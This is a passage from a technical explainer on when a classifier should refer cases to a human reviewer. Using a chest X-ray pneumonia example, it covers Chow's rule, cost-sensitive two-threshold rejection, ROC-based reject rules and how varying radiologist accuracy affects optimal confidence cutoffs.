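A hospital might still prefer a cutoff of 0.1, which limits conditional risk, if it thinks that no patient should face a risk above 10%. With the cutoff at 0.2, some patients get a reading that has almost a one in five chance of being wrong, even though staff may describe the policy as a 10% error limit. Selective risk is also an average, so it can be low even when the tool does poorly on one kind of patient, such as when pneumonia is rare and the tool misses much of it. Some researchers therefore set a separate limit for each class. Guan's method, for example, minimises the error rate of each class while limiting how often the classifier may abstain on each.

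### Only the order of the cases matters under a quota

To fill a 60% quota, the hospital has to know which 60% of its X-rays are riskiest, but it doesn't need to know how risky they are. Franc and colleagues capture this with the *proper uncertainty score*. A score $s$ is proper for a given classifier if, for every pair of inputs,

$$R(x) < R(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) < s(x').$$

Any score can replace the conditional risk $R(x)$ if cases with higher risk always get higher scores. Moving the cutoff to match gives the same decisions.

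Suppose the tool is overconfident and reports half its true probability of error. An X-ray with a true error probability of 0.4 gets a score of 0.2. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so referring the 60% with the highest scores still sends the radiologists the same X-rays.

If the hospital relies on a stated cost of 0.2 instead, it will compare the halved figures with 0.2 and let the tool decide X-rays whose true probability of error is as high as 0.4. It will then refer only 20% of all X-rays. The average loss will be $0.16 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.20$, the same as if it referred every X-ray. The correct cutoff would give an average loss of 0.16.

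With an error limit, the confidence ranking determines which X-rays the tool should take first, but the hospital also needs to know where to stop. It can find that point by taking a sample of X-rays with known diagnoses and counting the tool's errors as it goes down the ranked list. Franc and colleagues point to a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) that chooses the cutoff from a sample and comes with a statistical guarantee.

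A score can be calibrated without being proper, as with the earlier tool that gave every X-ray the same 90% confidence.

A common way to check a confidence score is to see whether accuracy on the remaining cases rises as the system refers more. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that accuracy never falls as the confidence cutoff rises if and only if the ranking has no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the system is more accurate than it is on all the cases above the band taken together. In one test on film ratings split by date, Doku used the number of past observations as the measure of confidence. As the cutoff rose, accuracy fell as often as it did when the system abstained at random.

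A score can pass this check without being proper. Suppose a score sorts cases into three groups of equal size, and the system is right on 80% of the lowest group, 75% of the middle one and 99% of the top one. Accuracy on the remaining cases rises from about 85% to 87% to 99% as the system refers one group after another, so there is no inversion zone. But with a quota of one third, the score refers the lowest group, when it should refer the middle one. Referring the middle group would give 89.5% accuracy on the remaining cases instead of 87%.

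### How much one more referral gains

As the hospital refers more X-rays, the tool makes fewer errors. The relation that Chow derived in 1970 gives the rate of exchange between the two. Let $g(u)$ be the density of cases with probability of error $u$. Hellman and Raviv wrote out the same integrals that year in terms of confidence, in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. For a cutoff $t$,

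$$R = \int_t^1 g(u)\,du, \qquad E = \int_0^t u\,g(u)\,du.$$

Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives $dR/dt = -g(t)$ and $dE/dt = t\,g(t)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t.$$

If the hospital lowers the cutoff slightly, the extra X-rays it refers are those right at the cutoff. The tool would have been wrong on a share $t$ of them, so each extra referral removes $t$ errors on average.

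In the example, $t = (1 - R)/2$, so $E = (1 - R)^2/4$. The last column of the table gives the average number of the tool's errors that each extra referral removes, counting from the row above.

| Cutoff $t$ | Referred, $R$ | Tool's errors, $E$ | Selective risk | Errors removed per extra referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
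| 0.2 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first referrals remove almost one error for every two X-rays referred. Once the hospital refers 80% of X-rays, radiologists must read ten more to remove one more of the tool's errors, and they will mislabel some of those ten themselves. Combes and Ferrie, restating Chow's result, note that each referral removes fewer errors as the desired error rate falls.

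The slope also gives the referral cost that a quota implies. A hospital that refers 60% of its X-rays is acting as if each referral cost 0.2 wrong labels. If its radiologists mislabel 10% of X-rays, their mistakes account for 0.1 of that cost, and the other 0.1 is the implied cost of the reading itself. If one more reading would actually cost the hospital less than 0.1 wrong labels, it should pay for more radiologist time. If a reading would cost more than that, the hospital should refer fewer X-rays than its quota allows.

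With the A and B X-rays, the curve is made of two straight lines. Up to a referral rate of 40%, each referral is of an X-ray like B and removes 0.30 errors on average. Each referral after that removes 0.08. The lines meet where the hospital refers every B and no A, and this is the best rule for any referral cost from 0.08 to 0.30. A hospital with X-rays like these could be very unsure of its referral cost and still refer the right ones. But in the evenly spread example, halving the cost from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the referral rate from 60% to 80%, which is the sensitivity that troubled Pietraszek.

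Chow's relation also gives the error rate without any correct labels. Rearranging the integrals gives

$$E + tR = \int_0^t R(u)\,du,$$

where $R(u)$ now means the referral rate with the cutoff at $u$. Everything on the right can be read off by running the tool on new X-rays and counting how many it would refer at each cutoff. In the example, the integral up to 0.2 is 0.16 and $tR$ is 0.12, which leaves $E = 0.04$. This works only if the tool's probabilities are correct. The overconfident tool that reports half its true probability of error would give an estimate of 0.02 for the same set of decisions.

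The three formulations lead to the same rule only while the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose the easiest X-rays start going to another clinic, so the tool's probability of error on the rest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. With the stated cost of 0.2, the cutoff stays the same, the hospital refers 75% of its X-rays, and selective risk rises to 0.15. With the 60% quota, the radiologists can't take any more cases, so the cutoff moves up to 0.26 and selective risk rises to 0.18. With the error limit of 0.1, every X-ray goes to a radiologist.

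## Unequal error costs: two cutoffs on the probability

So far the hospital has counted a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. But a missed pneumonia may go untreated, whereas a false alarm often leads to nothing worse than unnecessary antibiotics. Let $p$ be the posterior probability of pneumonia, $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). A correct label costs nothing, and a referral costs $c$, which for now is the same for every patient. The hospital has three options for each X-ray:

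- Acting on "negative" has an expected loss of $p\,C_{FN}$.
- Acting on "positive" has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$.
- Referring has an expected loss of $c$.

Referring beats "negative" when $p > c/C_{FN}$, and it beats "positive" when $p < 1 - c/C_{FP}$. The best rule therefore refers the X-ray when

$$\frac{c}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{C_{FP}}.$$

If both mistakes cost $L$, the range runs from $c/L$ to $1 - c/L$, which is Chow's rule for two labels.

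The range is empty unless its lower end is below its upper end, which requires $c/C_{FN} + c/C_{FP} < 1$, or

$$c < \frac{C_{FN}\,C_{FP}}{C_{FN} + C_{FP}}.$$

The right-hand side is the tool's largest expected loss on any X-ray when it picks the better label. Without referrals, the tool should switch from "negative" to "positive" at $p = C_{FP}/(C_{FN} + C_{FP})$, where the two labels have the same expected loss. That loss is the limit on $c$. With equal costs the limit is $L/2$, as before. It is always below the smaller of the two error costs, because calling every X-ray positive never loses more than $C_{FP}$ and calling every one negative never loses more than $C_{FN}$. Pietraszek derived the same condition but described the limit as the harmonic mean of the two costs, when it is half that.

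### When a miss costs ten times as much

Suppose $C_{FN} = 10$, $C_{FP} = 1$ and $c = 0.2$. Since $c$ is below its limit of $10/11$, or about 0.91, referral is worthwhile for some X-rays. These are the ones whose probability of a positive label is between $0.2/10 = 0.02$ and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. In the table, confidence is the probability of the more likely label.

| $p$ | Confidence | Loss from "negative" | Loss from "positive" | Loss from referring | Best action |
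|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | "negative" |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.20 | refer |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | refer |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 8.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | "positive" |

The hospital should refer the X-ray at $p = 0.03$, where the tool's confidence is 0.97, and act on the one at $p = 0.82$, where its confidence is 0.82. No confidence cutoff can do both, because a cutoff high enough to refer the first X-ray would also refer the second.

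Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Referring every X-ray gives an average loss of 0.200. The two-cutoff rule refers 78% of X-rays and reduces the average loss to 0.178. The best confidence cutoff, about 0.964, refers 93% and reduces the loss to 0.193, which is about a third of the possible reduction.

A single cutoff on conditional risk still works, because the result of Franc and colleagues holds for any loss function. With the better label, the conditional risk is the smaller of $10p$ and $1-p$. It rises from 0 to 0.91 at $p = 1/11$, then falls back to 0 at $p = 1$, crossing 0.2 at $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.8$. The two cutoffs on $p$ are therefore equivalent to a single cutoff of 0.2 on conditional risk. When both errors have the same loss, conditional risk is proportional to one minus confidence, so a cutoff on confidence works too.

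The label with the lowest expected loss may be the less likely one. If a referral cost 0.7 instead of 0.2, the tool would refer patients with probabilities from 0.07 to 0.3. At $p = 0.35$ it should answer "positive" itself, with an expected loss of 0.65, although the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia.

### A radiologist with constant sensitivity and specificity

A constant referral cost is hard to justify when errors cost different amounts, because the radiologist makes both kinds of mistake too. *Sensitivity*, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the probability that the radiologist says "positive" when the patient has pneumonia. *Specificity*, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the probability that the radiologist says "negative" when the patient doesn't. Suppose both are the same for every X-ray, and add the review fee $f$. The referral cost is then

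$$c(p) = f + p\,(1 - \mathrm{Se})\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,(1 - \mathrm{Sp})\,C_{FP},$$

which is a straight line in $p$. The expected losses from "negative" and "positive" are also straight lines, so referral still beats each of them on one side of a single crossing point. The referral region is again one interval, with ends

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{f + (1-\mathrm{Sp})\,C_{FP}}{\mathrm{Se}\,C_{FN} + (1-\mathrm{Sp})\,C_{FP}}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{\mathrm{Sp}\,C_{FP} - f}{(1-\mathrm{Se})\,C_{FN} + \mathrm{Sp}\,C_{FP}}.$$

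Take $\mathrm{Se} = \mathrm{Sp} = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, with the same error costs of 10 and 1. The referral cost is $0.3 + 0.9p$. It is below $10p$ when $p$ is above $0.3/9.1 \approx 0.033$, and below $1 - p$ when $p$ is below $0.7/1.9 \approx 0.368$, so referral is optimal between these two cutoffs. With a flawless radiologist at the same fee, the range was 0.02 to 0.8.

Most of the change is at the upper end. At $p = 0.5$ the tool can answer "positive" and lose 0.5 on average. The radiologist would miss one in ten pneumonias, and those misses alone cost $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.5$, so referral is worse once the fee and the false alarms are added. This radiologist is right on 90% of X-rays whatever the value of $p$, yet a referral costs 0.3 near $p = 0$ and 1.2 near $p = 1$. A radiologist who misses only 1% of pneumonias but raises a false alarm on 30% of healthy patients should see X-rays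 with $p$ between 0.049 and 0.625, including many that should not go to the first radiologist.

The interval exists only if

$$f < (\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1)\,\frac{C_{FN}\,C_{FP}}{C_{FN} + C_{FP}}.$$

This is the earlier limit multiplied by a measure of how well the radiologist tells the two kinds of patient apart. In the example the fee must be below $0.8 \times 0.91 \approx 0.73$. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, the radiologist calls sick and healthy patients positive equally often, and no fee is low enough. The inequality follows from a more general condition by Pietraszek, who let the cost of a referral depend on the patient's true class.

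*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the cutoffs for all six costs, one for each combination of a true class (positive or negative) and an action (answer "positive", answer "negative" or refer). Hu also points out that the costs are partly redundant, because different sets of costs can produce the same decisions. For example, the cutoffs 0.02 and 0.8 are also optimal if a miss costs 5.125, a false alarm costs 1, the fee is 0.1, and the radiologist never raises a false alarm but misses about 2.4% of pneumonias. So an auditor who knows only a hospital's cutoffs can't work out how bad the hospital considers a miss.

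### The same cutoffs in medicine

Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the threshold approach that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A clinician who suspects tuberculosis can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test and follow the result. The test corresponds to the radiologist, and its sensitivity and specificity determine a lower cutoff for testing (the test threshold) and an upper one (the test-treatment threshold). Setting $f = 0$ in the formulas for $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ gives these two thresholds.

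De Rooij and colleagues add that a test with a real cost or risk may not be worth doing even between these cutoffs, typically when the probability of disease is barely above the lower one. A fee narrows this range from both ends. In the pneumonia example, a fee of 0.2 raises the lower cutoff from 0.011 to 0.033 and lowers the upper one from 0.474 to 0.368.

The review also covers an experiment in which Boyles and colleagues (2017) asked clinicians whether they would test, treat or do neither for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability of tuberculosis above which clinicians would treat if they had no test, and used it to calculate the two cutoffs for a rapid molecular test. For a stable hospital patient, the treatment threshold was 79.6%, which makes testing worthwhile between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient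 with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 3.4% and the testing range was 0.08% to 23%. If the clinicians were minimising expected loss, they considered unnecessary treatment about four times as bad as a missed case for the stable patient, and a missed case about 28 times as bad as unnecessary treatment for the unstable patient.

These ratios depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. Most physicians say they would treat tuberculosis only when its probability is at least 20% to 50%, but calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment give a threshold of 2% to 3%. The stated thresholds imply that a missed case is one to four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, while the calculated ones imply 32 to 49 times. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that physicians give extra weight to harm caused by their treatment, and that regret and pressure on resources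 also raise the stated thresholds. This uncertainty mainly affects the lower cutoff. If a missed pneumonia costs 3 instead of 10, with $c$ still at 0.2, the lower cutoff rises from 0.02 to 0.067 and the upper one stays at 0.8.

### More than two labels

With more labels, the expected loss from answering $k$ is $\sum_y \eta_y(x)\,\ell(y,k)$, a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities. The referral cost is also such a sum if it is constant, or if the person's error rates depend only on the true label. For each of the $K$ answers, a flat boundary then separates the probabilities where referring is better from those where answering is better, and the rule refers a case when its probabilities fall on the referral side of all $K$ boundaries. The referral region is therefore *convex*, meaning that if the rule refers two cases, it also refers any case whose probabilities are a weighted average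 of theirs. With two labels, a convex region is an interval.

The boundaries are usually tilted, so a separate confidence cutoff for each label isn't enough. Suppose a tool can answer "normal", "pneumonia" or "tumour". Calling a pneumonia "normal" costs 10, calling a tumour "normal" costs 30, and a referral costs 0.2. On two X-rays the probability of "normal" is 0.987. The first has a 1% chance of pneumonia and a 0.3% chance of a tumour, so the conditional risk (expected loss) of answering "normal" is $0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19$, and the tool should give that answer. The second has the two chances reversed, so the risk is $0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33$, and the tool should refer. A cutoff of 0.2 on conditional risk separates the two X-rays.

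The argument requires the referral cost to depend on the case only through its posterior probabilities. If two X-rays with the same $p$ can differ in difficulty for the radiologist, the referral region need not be an interval.

### Finding the cutoffs from an ROC curve

Many classifiers with two labels produce a score that ranks cases roughly by probability but isn't itself a probability. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, found the two cutoffs for such a score from its *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve). Each point on the curve corresponds to one cutoff on the score, with every case above it called positive. The vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of actual positives above the cutoff, and the horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of actual negatives above it. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the classifier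 calls nothing positive, to (1, 1), where it calls everything positive. A score no better than guessing gives the diagonal.

The curve's slope contains the information that the referral rule needs. Lower the cutoff slightly, and the slope is the share of all positives this adds divided by the share of all negatives it adds. If there are $P$ positives and $N$ negatives in total, a case at that score has odds of being positive of

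$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{slope} \times \frac{P}{N}.$$

A cutoff on $p$ therefore corresponds to a slope. In the 10-to-1 example, the cutoffs 0.02 and 0.8 are odds of about 0.0204 and 4. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, $N/P = 9$, and the hospital should look for the points where the slope is 0.18 and 36. If pneumonia falls to one patient in fifty, the slopes become 1 and 196, so the cutoffs on the score change even though the cutoffs on $p$ stay the same.

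Tortorella started from a utility with benefits for correct answers and costs for errors and referrals. He showed that it splits into one term for each cutoff, so the two can be found separately. This works because the lower cutoff only determines which cases are called negative rather than referred, and the upper one does the same for positives. For each cutoff, points on the plot with equal utility lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the costs and on how common positives are. The best cutoff is at the last point where the line still touches the curve as it moves toward the upper left corner with its slope fixed. On real data the curve is jagged, and this point is always on its *convex hull*, the tightest outline around the curve that has no dents. If the slope for the lower cutoff isn't smaller than the slope for the upper one, the tool should refer nothing.

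Tortorella tested the method on medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. He trained a small neural network on 80% of the records and split the rest between measuring the ROC curve and testing the rule. The group with the highest scores on the hull, above 0.90, included 27% of the women with diabetes and 2% of the healthy women. The group with the lowest scores, below 0.10, included 4% of the women with diabetes and 42% of the healthy women.

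We can apply the 10-to-1 costs to this curve, assuming that diabetes is as common as in the full data. Women in the top group have diabetes with a probability of about 0.88, which is above the upper cutoff of 0.8, so the tool should answer "positive". In the next group the probability is about 0.61, which is between the cutoffs, so the tool should refer. In the lowest group it is about 0.05, which is still above the lower cutoff of 0.02, so the tool should refer these women too and would never answer "negative". A more accurate score might identify a group of women whose risk was low enough to clear without review.

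Tortorella used seven other sets of costs, all with a referral cost of 12.5 and a miss costing twice as much as a false alarm. In three sets, the rule referred some patients and had a higher utility on the test records than the same network without referral. For example, when a miss cost 400 and a false alarm 200, the utility rose from −40.0 to −26.1, and the rule referred 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of the healthy ones.

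In the other four sets, referral was never worthwhile, partly because Tortorella gave it no benefit, even though the second opinion might be right. A referral cost 12.5, while a correct answer by the tool had a benefit of 25 to 400. If a referral led to a correct diagnosis and counted for the same benefit, it would be worthwhile for some patients under all four sets.

*On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) connected Tortorella's method to a generalised version of Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2005 paper proved the two equivalent. They are equivalent because, by the formula for the odds, a slope on the exact ROC curve and a cutoff on the exact posterior probability pick out the same cases.

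With real data the two methods can disagree. The ROC method needs a score that ranks cases well, labelled cases to measure the curve, and the right proportion of positives. Chow's rule needs probability estimates that are accurate near the cutoffs. In *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007) concluded from experiments that Chow's rule is inappropriate when the estimates are unreliable. But the ROC curve is also an estimate. Hanczar and Zucker (2017) compute the referral region from the slope of the curve and report that their results depend directly on how accurately they estimate it.

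A referral quota removes the need to state $c$, but the best rule still depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Guan and colleagues ran Pietraszek's quota method on a data set with 335 positives and 3,842 negatives, with a referral limit of 30%. When both errors cost the same, the method referred 73% of the positives and found 26% of those it decided itself. When a miss cost twice as much as a false alarm, it referred 42% of the positives and found 73% of the rest. Guan and colleagues' method sets a separate referral limit for each class and moves the two cutoffs inward from the ends of the ROC curve until it meets both limits. With both limits at 30%, it referred 28% of the positives and found 83% of the rest. It doesn't need error costs, but someone has to choose the two limits, which affect the balance between misses and false alarms much as the costs would.

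### Double thresholds in deployed systems

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, present a procedure for setting both cutoffs in systems with human reviewers. Every case between the lower and upper cutoffs goes to a person. The operator sets a review budget, and the procedure tries many pairs of cutoffs and reports the best result for each amount of review.

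Muric and Minton first simulated 10,000 cases at a time, using 30 values for each threshold and 100 repetitions. Most of the simulated probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They measured performance with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of positive answers that are right) and *recall* (the share of actual positives that the system finds). When high and low probabilities were equally common, F1 reached about 0.93 with a review budget of 20%. Each additional review improved F1 by less than the one before.

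The best thresholds depend on the performance measure. If the aim is accuracy and the reviewers are always right, reviewing a case prevents an error with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, so reviewers should see the cases closest to 0.5. With F1, the best single threshold is half the F1 score it achieves, so it is at most 0.5. The best review region may not be symmetric.

Muric and Minton leave unequal error costs to future work, but the formulas above show what would change. With error costs of 10 and 1 and perfect reviewers, a review saves the smaller of $10p$ and $1-p$. Reviews are therefore most valuable near $p = 1/11$, and a case at 0.1 should come before one at 0.5. As the budget shrinks, the review region narrows around $1/11$ instead of 0.5. Their search only tried upper thresholds of 0.50 or more, so it would miss some of these solutions, such as the upper cutoff of 0.368 that was best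 for the radiologist with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

Their formal objective is the expected number of true positives, which a system could maximise by calling every case positive without any review. A footnote allows a weighted combination of correct decisions and errors instead. Some penalty for false alarms is needed to rule out calling every case positive.

Muric and Minton also applied the procedure to their company's system for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The calculated F1 was above 0.985, with fewer than 3% of the pairs going to review. They had no correct labels for these pairs, so they calculated F1 from the system's own probabilities, assuming that these were calibrated and that reviewers made no mistakes. They describe the result as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real scores. If the system is overconfident, the calculated F1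 will be too high, just as Chow's estimate of the error rate without labels would be too low.

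## Human accuracy that differs from case to case

So far the radiologist has been equally accurate on every X-ray, or at least on every X-ray with the same true label. Real radiologists find some X-rays harder than others, and these may or may not be the ones that are hard for the tool. To see what this changes, go back to equal error costs, with one wrong label as the unit of loss, and let human accuracy $a(x)$ vary with the input. The expected losses are still $1 - m(x)$ for acting on the tool's answer and $f + 1 - a(x)$ for a referral, so referral is better when

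$$a(x) - m(x) > f.$$

The left side is the *gain* from referral, the increase in the probability of a correct answer. The rule refers a case when the gain exceeds the review fee. If $a$ is constant, this is Chow's rule with cutoff $a - f$.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the same rule for cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one. The cost of running the larger model replaces the review fee. They also showed that a wrong referral decision raises the expected loss by the distance between $a(x) - m(x)$ and $f$. The increase is close to zero for a borderline case. Referring a case on which the person is 20 points less accurate than the tool raises the loss by 0.20 plus the fee.

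The human accuracy in the rule is the accuracy of whoever will read the X-ray. Suppose three of a hospital's five radiologists would see a patient's pneumonia on the X-ray and the other two would miss it. A majority vote would be right, but one of the five chosen at random would be right with probability 0.6. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove a similar point for numerical predictions in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. If the true severity of a disease is 5, and half the experts say 3 and half say 7, the average prediction has no error, but each expert has a squared error of 4. A referral rule based on the average prediction would refer too many cases on which experts disagree.

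### Where a human advantage can come from

Suppose the person knows nothing about the patient beyond the X-ray, and answers "label $k$" with probability $q_k(x)$. Among patients with this X-ray, the person's answer is then unrelated to which of them are ill, so

$$a(x) = \sum_k q_k(x)\,\eta_k(x) \le \max_k \eta_k(x).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the posterior probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the tool always gives the most likely label, $m(x)$ equals that largest probability, and the gain from referral is never positive, even when referral carries no penalty. For the gain to be positive, the person must have information that the tool lacks, or the tool must be giving a label that is not the most likely one given the information it has.

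In the first example, the tool had exact probabilities and was right on 70% of X-rays like B, while the radiologist was right on 90%, so the radiologist must have known something the tool didn't. Suppose a quarter of patients with X-rays like B have had a fever for days, and 90% of them have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. Overall, 30% have pneumonia, as before. A radiologist who knows about the fever answers "positive" for patients who have had it and "negative" for the others, and is right 90% of the time in both groups.

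Extra information helps only if it can change the answer. On X-rays like A, the probability of pneumonia is 0.92. If the patient's history raises it to 0.97 for half the patients and lowers it to 0.87 for the other half, the best answer is still "positive" for both groups, so the history doesn't help. The radiologist was right on 90% of X-rays like A, slightly less than the tool. Someone who had all the tool's information and used it perfectly would be right at least as often as the tool, so the radiologist must have misread some of them.

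The other source of gain is model error. If the tool calls X-rays like B "positive", it is right 30% of the time, and a radiologist who looks at the same image and says "negative" is right 70% of the time. Cascades usually depend on this kind of gain, because both models receive the same input. When they give the same label, they are equally likely to be right, so running the larger model does not improve accuracy. Jitkrittum and colleagues argue that confidence-based referral is hard to improve on if the second model's probabilities are exactly correct and the first model is also accurate. If the first model always picks the most likely label, the second adds no accuracy and the best policy is never to run it.

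Researchers can test whether a person uses information beyond the recorded features without knowing what that information is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) compares the person's prediction with the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. If the person uses no other information, the prediction and the outcome should be unrelated within each group. The paper applies the test to emergency physicians' admission decisions to find out whether they use information that a common risk score leaves out.

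Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses the same kind of test on college advisers, who may know things that aren't in a student's record, such as a family emergency. It warns that a variable the researchers failed to account for can produce a relationship by itself, and that the test can't establish whether an adviser's action made a good outcome more likely or merely changed its probability. For referral, there is also the problem that a doctor with real extra information may still be less accurate than the tool, because the doctor misreads information that both have.

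People may also fail to use what they know. According to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), decision-makers in many settings have no clear idea what information the algorithm has or lacks.

Okati and colleagues prove that some referral policy beats full automation if the human's loss is lower than the model's on at least one group of cases that actually occurs, however much better the model is overall. Their proof assumes no review fee. With a fee of $f$, the human's loss on that group must be lower than the model's by more than $f$.

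### When a confidence cutoff is best at every fee

The rule needs $a(x)$, which the hospital may not know. A cutoff on confidence is much simpler, and it can still be the best rule when human accuracy varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which this holds at every fee. For every pair of cases $x$ and $x'$,

$$m(x) \le m(x') \iff m(x) - a(x) \le m(x') - a(x').$$

For a confidence threshold to be optimal at every fee, sorting the cases by the model's accuracy must give the same order as sorting them by the model's advantage over the person. The best rule refers the cases where that advantage is smallest or most negative, and the fee determines how many. If the two orders are the same, the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence are also the 30% that gain the most from referral, and the same holds for any other percentage. The hospital can then find the best confidence cutoff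 for each fee.

The two orders agree whenever the person is equally accurate on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that constant accuracy is sufficient for this but not necessary. They also say that confidence-based referral is optimal "if and only if" the two orders agree, but they prove only the "if", and the "only if" is false.

Suppose the radiologist is exactly 10 points more accurate than the tool on every X-ray, so that $a(x) = m(x) + 0.1$. The model's advantage is then $-0.1$ everywhere, so all the cases tie. Sorting by $m$ ranks these tied cases, so the two orders disagree and the condition fails. But every referral gains 0.1, so referring any 30% of the X-rays raises accuracy by 3 points, and the 30% with the lowest confidence are as good a choice as any. The hospital should refer every X-ray if the fee is below 0.1 and none if it is above 0.1, and a confidence cutoff can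 implement either policy.

A weaker condition is enough. The gain must never be larger on a case with higher $m$, and cases with equal $m$ must have equal gains. (Cases with zero or negative gain need not be compared with each other, because no fee would make referring them worthwhile.) If two cases violate this condition, then at some fee between their gains the hospital should refer the one with the larger gain and keep the other, which no cutoff on confidence can do.

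### When a cutoff is best at one fee

A hospital usually has one fee $f$, so its cutoff only has to work at that fee. This requires that $a(x) - m(x) - f$ change sign at most once as $m(x)$ rises, from positive to negative. Every case below the crossing point is then worth referring, and no case above it is. The gain $a(x) - m(x)$ can rise and fall on either side as long as it doesn't cross $f$ again. Cases with equal $m(x)$ can have different gains, but those gains must all be on the same side of $f$.

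Suppose a hospital's X-rays are in five groups of equal size.

| Tool's confidence | Radiologist's accuracy | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The gain rises between the first two groups, so even the weaker condition fails. At a fee of 0.10 this makes no difference, because only the first three groups are worth referring and any cutoff between 0.75 and 0.85 refers exactly those. At a fee of 0.25, the hospital should refer only the group at 0.65. But any cutoff that includes this group also includes the one at 0.55, where the loss of 0.05 per referral cancels the gain of 0.05 per referral at 0.65. No confidence cutoff therefore does better than referring nothing, while referring only the group at 0.65 saves 0.05 per X-ray on a fifth of the X-rays.

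So a hospital that has checked its cutoff at one fee can't assume that another cutoff will work when radiologists' time becomes more expensive.

### A person whose accuracy rises with the model's

Often the cases that are easy for the model are also easy for the person. The simplest way to describe this is a straight line, $a = \alpha + \beta m$. The gain minus the fee is then

$$a - m - f = (\alpha - f) - (1 - \beta)\,m.$$

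When $\beta$ is below 1, the gain falls as $m$ rises. Both conditions hold, and the rule refers a case when

$$m < \frac{\alpha - f}{1 - \beta}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$, the cutoff is $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ mean that the radiologist makes half as many mistakes as the tool on each kind of X-ray. Referral therefore removes half of the tool's errors, so it raises accuracy by at least 0.05 only if the tool is wrong at least 10% of the time. The radiologist is right on 80% of X-rays when the tool's confidence is 0.6 and on 95% at the cutoff. With $\beta = 0$, the formula gives $\alpha - f$, the cutoff for a person with constant accuracy.

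If the hospital doesn't know about the relationship, it might use the radiologist's average accuracy instead. If the tool's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, that average is 0.875, which gives a cutoff of 0.825. The hospital then fails to refer the 15% of X-rays with confidence between 0.825 and 0.9. This reduces the average saving per X-ray by only about 0.003, from 0.08 under the best rule, because the gain from referring those X-rays is only slightly above the fee.

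The closer $\beta$ is to 1, the more the cutoff changes with the fee. If a radiologist makes 90% as many mistakes as the tool ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$), the cutoff is 0.8 when the fee is 0.02 and 0.7 when it is 0.03.

At $\beta = 1$ the gain is $\alpha$ on every case, as in the counterexample above, so confidence doesn't help choose among cases. The hospital should refer all of them or none.

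When $\beta$ is above 1, the gain from referral rises with the tool's confidence, so if it changes sign, it goes from negative to positive. Take $\alpha = -0.25$ and $\beta = 1.5$, for a tool whose confidence is always between 0.5 and 0.8. The radiologist is right 50% of the time when the tool's confidence is 0.5, and 95% of the time when it is 0.8. With a fee of 0.05, the hospital should refer the X-rays with confidence above 0.6 and let the tool decide the rest. This could happen if the tool's least confident answers were on images too blurred for anyone to read, while on clear images a radiologist saw details that the tool missed.

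This pattern can't continue up to full confidence. Human accuracy is at most 1, so the gain from referral is at most $1 - m$, and no case with $m$ above $1 - f$ is worth referring to anyone.

### Specialists and cases that are hard for everyone

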